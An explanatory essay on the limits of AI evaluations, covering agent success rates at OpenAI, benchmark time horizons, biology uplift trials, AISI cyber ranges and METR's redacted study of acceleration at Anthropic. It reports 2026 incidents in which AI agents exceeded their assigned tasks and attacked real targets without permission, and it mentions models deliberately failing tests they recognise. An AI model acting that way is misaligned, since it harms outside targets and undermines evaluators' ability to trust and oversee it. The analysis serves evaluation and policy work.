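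OpenAI's researchers say they value their agents highly. When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Some also complained that the agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that needed close checking. The researchers did not have to give anything up when they answered, and METR's first trial is a reason not to treat people's enthusiasm as a measurement of time saved.

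The rise in success rates is more informative, but better models may not account for all of it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Suppose agents only monitor training runs, succeeding 79% of the time, and write code for running finished models, succeeding 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks and both rates stay the same, the average success rate rises from 30% to 47% even though the model hasn't improved.

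OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) found signs of such a shift. Researchers' use of agents had grown notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, which have the highest success rates in the table. But researchers were also delegating longer and more ambitious tasks, which would push the average down. OpenAI sorts tasks by length before comparing them, which removes part of the problem, but two tasks that would each take a person three hours can still be very different for an agent.

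The success rate also depends on how success is defined. In the September report, an AI system classified the outcomes and estimated how long a person would have needed, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The report also counted tasks as successes when a person had stepped in. This happened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so counting only successes without help would have cut the success rate for tasks of that length by more than half.

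### Are benchmark estimates 33 times too high?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared these internal results with time horizons. He calculated that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. At Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model, the figure was about nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concluded that charts of time horizons are badly misleading about both current capabilities and their growth.

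Naam's figures imply benchmark horizons of nearly nine hours for OpenAI's agents and about six for Google's. METR didn't measure either horizon. Naam derived them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five extra points. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, an older model. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Part of the 33-fold gap therefore depends on extending METR's results to models it hadn't tested, using a rule that nobody has been able to check at that level.

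The human times aren't equivalent either. METR's outside testers took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the software. Naam acknowledges a difference of up to tenfold. Dividing by ten reduces the gap from 33 to 3.3 at OpenAI and from 41 to 4.1 at Google. With the full range from METR's comparison, OpenAI's gap would be between 1.8 and 6.6. This correction applies only if the companies' estimates refer to people who already know the work. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for a competent newcomer, like METR's testers, OpenAI's gap remains 33.

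A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates shows that the choice of an 80% success rate also has a large effect. We can treat two-to-four-hour tasks as taking 2.8 hours and four-to-eight-hour tasks as taking 5.7, then draw METR's curve through the two success rates for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
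| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon hardly moved, which agrees with Naam's claim that it grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from benchmark trends. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is faster than METR's long-run doubling time of seven months. The two horizons can grow at such different rates because success rose proportionally more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length.

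The gap between benchmarks and internal work is also smaller at 50% success. METR considers its measurements reliable up to 16 hours, about seven times OpenAI's 133 minutes. Naam also cites Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and estimates 30 to 40 hours for the best current models. If Todd means 50% success, his estimate is 14 to 18 times OpenAI's figure.

Two bands of task length are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% horizons in the table lie far outside both. Success on tasks that take a person 10 or 20 minutes could be quite different from what the curve predicts. Changes in what researchers delegate also affect these numbers. Still, the numbers suggest that Naam's evidence is mainly about reliability. OpenAI's agents can do much longer tasks than they could in March, but people can't yet count on them even for fairly short ones.

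The tasks also differ. METR writes its instructions in advance and checks that people can solve its tasks, whereas a researcher may give an agent a vague request or ask for something impossible. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for failures of the agents' tools. Nobody steps in during METR's tests, but a researcher may step in because she has changed her mind. The agent then doesn't count as having succeeded without help, even if it would have finished the original task.

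Naam is right that a horizon of several hours on a benchmark doesn't mean that a company can hand over several hours of work to a model. METR has said the same. But the factors of 33 and 41 combine an extrapolated horizon, different human baselines and different definitions of success, so we can't infer from them how inaccurately the benchmarks measure the abilities they test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from the same week, describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

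### Unrepresentative tasks, slow adoption and bottlenecks

When a model does well in tests but changes little in practice, the tests may have left out the difficult parts of the work, people may not be using the model much, or something else may be holding the work up. If the tests leave out abilities that the work needs, output will rise only when models acquire them. If people are slow to adopt AI, output can keep rising for years even if models stop improving. If another part of the process is causing the delay, a better model may make no difference.

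Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why AI hadn't automated most tasks that take people under an hour, since the best models of the time had a time horizon of about an hour. One of his answers was that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, as METR also found. If researchers had measured horizons with chess instead of software, the computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days.

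Ho's other example was email. Models could already write a plausible message in seconds, but they lacked context, such as what two colleagues had agreed over lunch or whether the sender wanted to encourage or politely discourage a job applicant. Benchmark tasks supply all the necessary information because they would otherwise be unfair, but in an office, finding it can be most of the work. Companies can give a model access to calendars and documents, but recording everyone's conversations would raise serious privacy and security problems.

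It's harder to tell how much slow adoption matters. Ho cites a 2025 survey in which 27% of respondents said they never intentionally used AI at work. Of these, 58% said the tools weren't helpful, required or used for their work, while 14% said they didn't understand how to use them and 12% didn't trust them. This suggests that most non-users weren't held back by a lack of skill or trust, but the most common answer combines several reasons. It includes people whose employer hasn't introduced AI and people who think AI wouldn't help them, some of whom may be wrong.

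Use varies a great deal even at OpenAI, where staff have the newest models and know them well. In October, the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at the company's list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. At the 90th percentile, it was worth $23,000 a day. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI attributes the rise since September partly to more expensive models and changes in how the agents work, so the increase doesn't show how much more work the agents did. Still, the rise makes it unlikely that people at ordinary companies have already found the best ways to use current models. But slow adoption can't explain the failures counted in OpenAI's success rates, because those rates include only tasks already given to an agent.

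The clearest evidence of bottlenecks comes from software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads didn't show a matching increase. The developers had adopted AI and were producing more code with it, so neither a lack of adoption nor an inability to write code can explain the gap between activity and releases.

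A simple formula shows how such a difference can arise. If coding takes up a share $f$ of the time needed for a release, AI makes it $s$ times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, then output is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

An increase of 180% means that $s$ is 2.8. Releases would then rise by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work. The rest might be deciding what to build, reviewing code, testing it and talking to users. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. The calculation treats more coding activity as faster coding. This may overstate the speedup, since AI may write longer programs or code that nobody ends up using. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the repairs that had passed the automatic checks, which shows how extra code can create work for reviewers.

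The lack of additional downloads is another problem. People don't have more time for new software just because developers write it faster. A model that doubled the number of releases would still produce little benefit if few people wanted them, and no test of coding ability can measure whether people do.

OpenAI expects similar limits in its own research. In September it wrote that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that computing power may increasingly limit progress. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents may not be the only cause. Infobae reports that METR found Anthropic improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before, and that METR attributed most of the speedup to AI. If that estimate is right, bottlenecks have so far slowed AI research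 less than ordinary software development.

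## Do tests of dangerous capabilities show how much harm a model could do?

The bottlenecks that keep a capable model from raising a company's output can also keep it from doing harm. A model that scores high on a test will cause harm only if four conditions are met. The model must have the relevant knowledge or skill. A person must be able to get it from the model and use it, unless an AI agent acts alone. The attempt must then succeed in a laboratory or on somebody's network. Finally, the attempt must do damage despite defences, such as a security team that notices an intrusion.

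Suppose 1,000 people a year try a certain kind of cyberattack, 2% of them break in, and defenders stop 90% of the break-ins before they do damage. That leaves two damaging attacks a year. If a model doubles the break-in rate, there will be four. If it also makes attacks so easy that 5,000 people try, there will be 20. Tests can help estimate the change in the break-in rate, but no test of a model can measure how many people will try.

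| Kind of evidence | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Knowledge in the model | Whether anyone can use the answers |
| Computer tasks done by people with and without AI | Help to a real person | Whether that person could do the physical work |
| Laboratory trial | Help to a real person, and success at separate physical tasks | Whether they could finish a whole project, and what defences would do |
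| Simulated computer network | The model's own skill at a whole attack | Safeguards on the model and people defending the network |
| Real incidents | Success against real targets, sometimes damage | How often attempts fail |

### From virology questions to the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR (2026) post about the laboratory trial described below. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the test on a newer model, states that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The report also left out 172 of the 279 questions because they need images, although people in a laboratory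 have to judge many things by eye.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps real people by giving novices biology tasks to do on a computer. Novices with AI did better than those with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, reports that AI raised the novices' accuracy from 5% to 17%, which means they still got about five in six answers wrong.

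In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. A randomly chosen 77 could use the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or gave them written procedures. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies add to block dangerous requests.

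The core sequence consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

AI may still have helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion study, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

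The researchers pooled all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without it (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance, because they chose the analysis after seeing the results. But people with AI also got further through the tasks, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. On this evidence, mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest help in the laboratory, and a very large effect is unlikely.

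### Why the trial settles little about later models

One explanation for such a small effect is tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on it for protection, because they think the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives both views some support. More than half of the novices without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher, but hardly anyone completed the core sequence.

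Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. Of the 60 people with AI who asked for materials, 31 used the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong method in their last attempt. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original count had suggested that most of the 60 lacked practical skill, because 56 had asked for the right materials and only 12 completed the task, but many of those 56 had also asked for wrong pieces of DNA.

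If all 60 people had found a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, better models can avoid giving bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

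A null result with mid-2025 models is therefore weak evidence of what a novice could do with a later one. The models changed even during the trial, when GPT-5 came out on day 28. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. METR notes in its post that in-depth studies often don't fit into companies' release schedules. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

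Companies can test each new model more quickly in simulation than in an eight-week trial. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own, with harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. The test is easier to repeat than the trial, but it doesn't involve a novice or any physical work.

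### Simulated attacks on computer networks

In cybersecurity, a model can carry out an attack itself, so one test can cover more of the steps towards harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average, it completed 22 steps.

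The model started with access to the network. The network had no human defenders or defensive software, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alert. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Alerts matter because an attacker can try more than once. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and defenders notice each failed attempt with probability $d$ and then shut the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker eventually gets in is

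$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,d}$$

If $s$ is 0.3 and nobody is watching, the attacker will get in sooner or later. If defenders notice half of the failed attempts ($d$ = 0.5), the attacker's chance of getting in falls to 46%, and if they notice all of them, it falls to 30%. Tests on the range estimated $s$ with $d$ set to zero, so they couldn't show how much a security team would reduce the danger.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help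 Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168.

Zero Energy's computers had automatic protection, but there were still no people responding to the attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network setup also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside.

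The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a description of the models' abilities, since a bigger budget, a better harness or human guidance might have improved the results. But it doesn't apply to their chances against a well-defended company, because the missing security staff, the disabled protections and the set-up mistake all made the network easier to attack. AISI, as quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, says a real attacker would also have to deal with the safeguards and monitoring on the model, get into the network, and avoid or outpace its defenders.

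Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a different kind of test, which tries to be both realistic and repeatable by testing models on real software under fixed conditions. It explains that tests with a known solution are easy to repeat but limited to weaknesses that someone has planted or documented. Searching for unknown weaknesses in live systems is more realistic, but the results depend partly on timing and luck, so it's hard to compare models.

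### Did the tests foretell the intrusions of 2026?

Starting in July 2026, AI companies and AISI disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks during evaluations and acted against real targets without permission. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's incident as one of several across the sector. These incidents are a rare chance to compare test results with events outside a simulation.

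The test results from April and May gave good reason to expect that an agent with network access could get through weak defences. On 11 June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence, partly because sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger. The intrusions count against the idea that such abilities existed only in simulations and company announcements.

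But AISI had explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack the simulated network, so the range results couldn't show whether agents would attack targets that nobody had given them. The later incidents depended partly on what agents did beyond their instructions. Anyone who relied on the range results alone would have considered only the danger from people who misuse models.

The incidents don't provide a success rate either. AISI saw the behaviour in a small number of runs, in which it had given agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools. People outside the organisations involved can't tell how many other targets would have resisted. Evidence from criminal attacks is even less precise. The Jakarta Post reports that the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department were recent targets of "AI-assisted" attacks, which could mean that a model ran the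 whole operation or just wrote a convincing email.

The intrusions also made realistic testing harder. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls on internet access. It ran Zero Energy offline, which protects outsiders but takes away tools that real attackers have.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

As with other tests, a model that fails on a cyber range may still have the ability being tested. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, since it had got stuck in the office systems. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

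It's easy to lose this distinction when reporting results. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* said in April that AISI had found the model couldn't reliably attack hardened networks. AISI had said only that it didn't know whether the model could, because its test ranges had no active defences.

How much we can learn from a failure depends on elicitation. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have a dangerous ability or to lack it, and that a test would bring the ability out with probability $e$ if the model had it. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

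$$\frac{1-e}{2-e}$$

The probability that a model has the capability despite failing the test is 9% with very good elicitation ($e = 0.9$) and 33% with $e = 0.5$. With $e = 0.2$ it is 44%, so a failure hardly changes what we should believe. But a genuine success would raise the probability to 100%, however poor the elicitation.

Evaluators often have reason to think $e$ is well below 1. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested how far 18 models could get through an intrusion without any supporting software, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. The Next Web's article on the test is headlined *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that its tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because it hadn't tuned the tests for them. A model can also fail a test because its computing budget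 is too small, or it may fail on purpose because it recognises the test.

Even with perfect elicitation, a few failures can't rule out a modest success rate. A model that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing ten attempts in a row. That success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying without anyone noticing.

### What "cannot rule out" tells an official

Many AI companies have safety policies that set thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. To conclude that a model is below a threshold, a company has to show that the model lacks an ability, and the model's failure on tests is weak evidence of that. When a model comes close, the company may therefore write that it "cannot rule out" that the model has crossed the threshold.

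When a model succeeds at a test, its developer can say something firmer than that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability under its own policy, and *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support this rating. Tests in biology are less likely to produce such clear evidence, because nobody can responsibly ask novices to make a dangerous virus to find out whether AI helps. Companies will probably have to keep using "cannot rule out" in biology for longer.

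For an official, the phrase means that the company's tests no longer provide enough reassurance, so safety depends more on safeguards and outside defences. It doesn't give a probability, so in the example above, a company could truthfully use it whether the chance that the model had the ability was 9% or 44%. It also doesn't specify whether people could use the ability to cause harm. A company may be unable to rule out that a model knows enough to help with a weapon, yet have good reason to think that most people couldn't use that knowledge.

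The official can learn more by asking the company how hard it tried to draw out the ability, how likely it thinks the model is to have it, and what test result would have let it rule the ability out. If no result would have done so, the company would have written the same words about any model, so they contain no information about this one. Whether the official can insist on answers depends on what the law requires companies to disclose.

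Some decisions don't need a precise estimate of how much harm a model could do. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy results shouldn't be read as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But Help Net Security reports that he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own. He also expected open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. When people run these models on their own computers, the developers can't monitor or block what they do with them.

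Haigh advised organisations to fix known weaknesses within hours, disconnect systems that don't need to be online and keep tested backups. He acknowledged that none of this was new. This advice is good whether models can break into 5% of networks or 50%. Deciding whether to delay a model's release is much harder, because that depends on how much harm the model would add, which none of these tests can measure.

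## How much of the evidence can outsiders see?

The company that builds a model usually decides who may examine it before release and what they may publish, so outsiders have to take part of most evaluations on trust. A study that METR published on 5 November 2026 is an extreme case. METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal evidence than outsiders normally see, but the published version leaves out most of the evidence METR found most useful.

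### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research. It worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes METR's summary of the data it saw. The data included internal benchmark scores, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. METR got most of what it asked for, though The Indian Express reports that Anthropic refused a small number of requests.

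The scores covered three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This range is sensibly wider than the confidence interval, which doesn't account for doubts about the index itself. The AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Infobae adds that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later progress look fast.

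METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, so if the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, or about 38% of current progress.

The published evidence for the 80% is fairly weak. Staff said in interviews that AI had helped them a great deal. In informal polls they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. The timing of the acceleration also supports the 80% less than it seems to. Luisa Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, points out that the acceleration seems to have begun around when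 Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

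Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

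Christiano's case for publication involved a similar trade-off, but he was mainly discussing results about what models can do. Details of how a company improves its models are more useful to competitors, and most of the public needs them less. McCandlish's safety argument is therefore plausible. But Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, also had a commercial reason to make the same redactions, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains a given omission.

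Critics answered that Anthropic could show the full report to a few people without publishing it. On 4 December, Anthropic declined to give an unredacted copy to Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee responsible for business, science and technology. In a letter to the company that day, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still share it with his committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the report.

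Byrne has a good answer to the argument about helping competitors, since a parliamentary committee doesn't build AI models. If the committee had confidential access, everyone else would still have to rely on somebody's judgement, but they could compare the committee's judgement with METR's.

Outsiders may learn an evaluator's conclusion without being able to check it. Suppose Cara and Dan both think there is a 30% chance that AI progress has doubled in speed. They agree that if it has, an evaluator will report this 90% of the time. If it hasn't, Cara thinks the evaluator will wrongly report a doubling 10% of the time, and Dan thinks 60%. After the evaluator reports a doubling, Cara's estimate rises to 79% and Dan's to 39%. They agreed before the report and are now 40 points apart because they can judge it only by how much they trust the evaluator. If they could see the data, they could look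 for the mistakes that Dan suspects.

A conclusion published without its evidence can still improve people's beliefs if the evaluator deserves trust. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, though companies give it free access to their models. METR has also criticised Anthropic. In May, it reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey whose sample and wording made it poor evidence.

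Readers also have reason for caution, because METR described its flow of information as relatively narrow and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Readers can't see most of what the team disagreed about, so they can't tell how much the disagreements would matter to them.

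An objection from the philosopher Toby Ord shows how the redactions limit debate. According to Luisa Rodriguez, Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. This in effect treats about a quarter of the past year's gain as a jump that won't recur every year, which is reasonable if earlier large training runs are adjusted in the same way.

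Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic hadn't redacted. METR does say the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but outsiders can't test his reply as they can Ord's objection.

Outsiders can check some of the study with public scores. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with the company's own past. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its models might have been less closely tuned to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but said he came away convinced. His check is valuable because it didn't rely on METR's judgement, but public data can't confirm that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

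### When the strongest models are internal

Even perfect public data describes only the models that companies have released. If capability grows by $g$ points a month and the public sees each model $L$ months after the company's own staff start using it, the public record is behind by

$$gL$$

points. With growth of 1.25 points a month and a lag of four months, the gap is 5 points. If growth doubles and the lag stays the same, the gap doubles to 10 points. Outsiders then underestimate the best existing model by more than before, even though companies are no slower to release their models.

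The lag also delays the discovery that progress has sped up. Suppose the rate of progress doubled in October 2025, from 15 points a year to 30. By October 2026, the best model inside the company would have gained 30 points. With a four-month lag, the best public model would have gained 25, because its gains would come from four months at the old rate and eight at the new one. Outsiders would calculate that progress was 1.67 times as fast as before, when it was twice as fast.

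The difference in Anthropic's case was about this size, although METR used a different calculation. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document in which Anthropic describes the model and the tests it ran, reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Both figures fall within the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so they are statistically compatible.

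The unreleased models matter more for deciding whether Mythos was a single jump or part of a faster trend. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could argue that it was a single jump, and that progress before and after it was no faster than usual. If so, later models should return to the old rate of growth. The scores of the three internal models make that argument hard to defend, because they continue the faster trend. Outsiders can test whether the trend holds once Anthropic releases these models or similar ones, but by then the company will probably have stronger models in use.

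An internal model's lead also depends on how it is measured. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it a broad range of other skills. If so, a general index would understate its lead in the ability that matters most for speeding up AI research.

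CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025, says the increasing automation of AI research could cause major strategic surprise. Models used inside a company make surprise more likely because tests tied to public release come too late to show what those models are doing. According to a summary on METR's *Updates* page, METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release doesn't adequately manage the risks, since models can be dangerous before they are released.

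### What companies choose to report

A company can mislead readers without publishing a false number. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and wrote that it seemed "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

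In Anthropic's defence, 1.97 is less than 2, and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader of the public version could reasonably have guessed 1.3. According to KSL, METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Luisa Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged, in a filing for its sale of shares, that it crossed the threshold.

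Companies also choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose two models are equally good on average, but the gap between their scores varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points. A company that publishes only the benchmarks its model wins will show an average lead of about 4 points. Companies can be selective about test settings too. OpenAI announced Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without mentioning the harness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes previously unreported internal data. Outsiders can learn from it, but they don't know what other measures the company looked at and left out.

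Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many variants of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

Choosing the best of many privately tested variants inflates its score. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will be about two standard errors above the variant's true level on average. Private testing is partly legitimate when variants really differ, since a company should release its best version. But readers need to know how many variants the company tried, because the ordinary confidence interval for the winner's score doesn't account for the selection.

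The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about such things as their training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025). Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the addition of new companies. Because the index measures only disclosure, a high score doesn't show that a company's test results are right.

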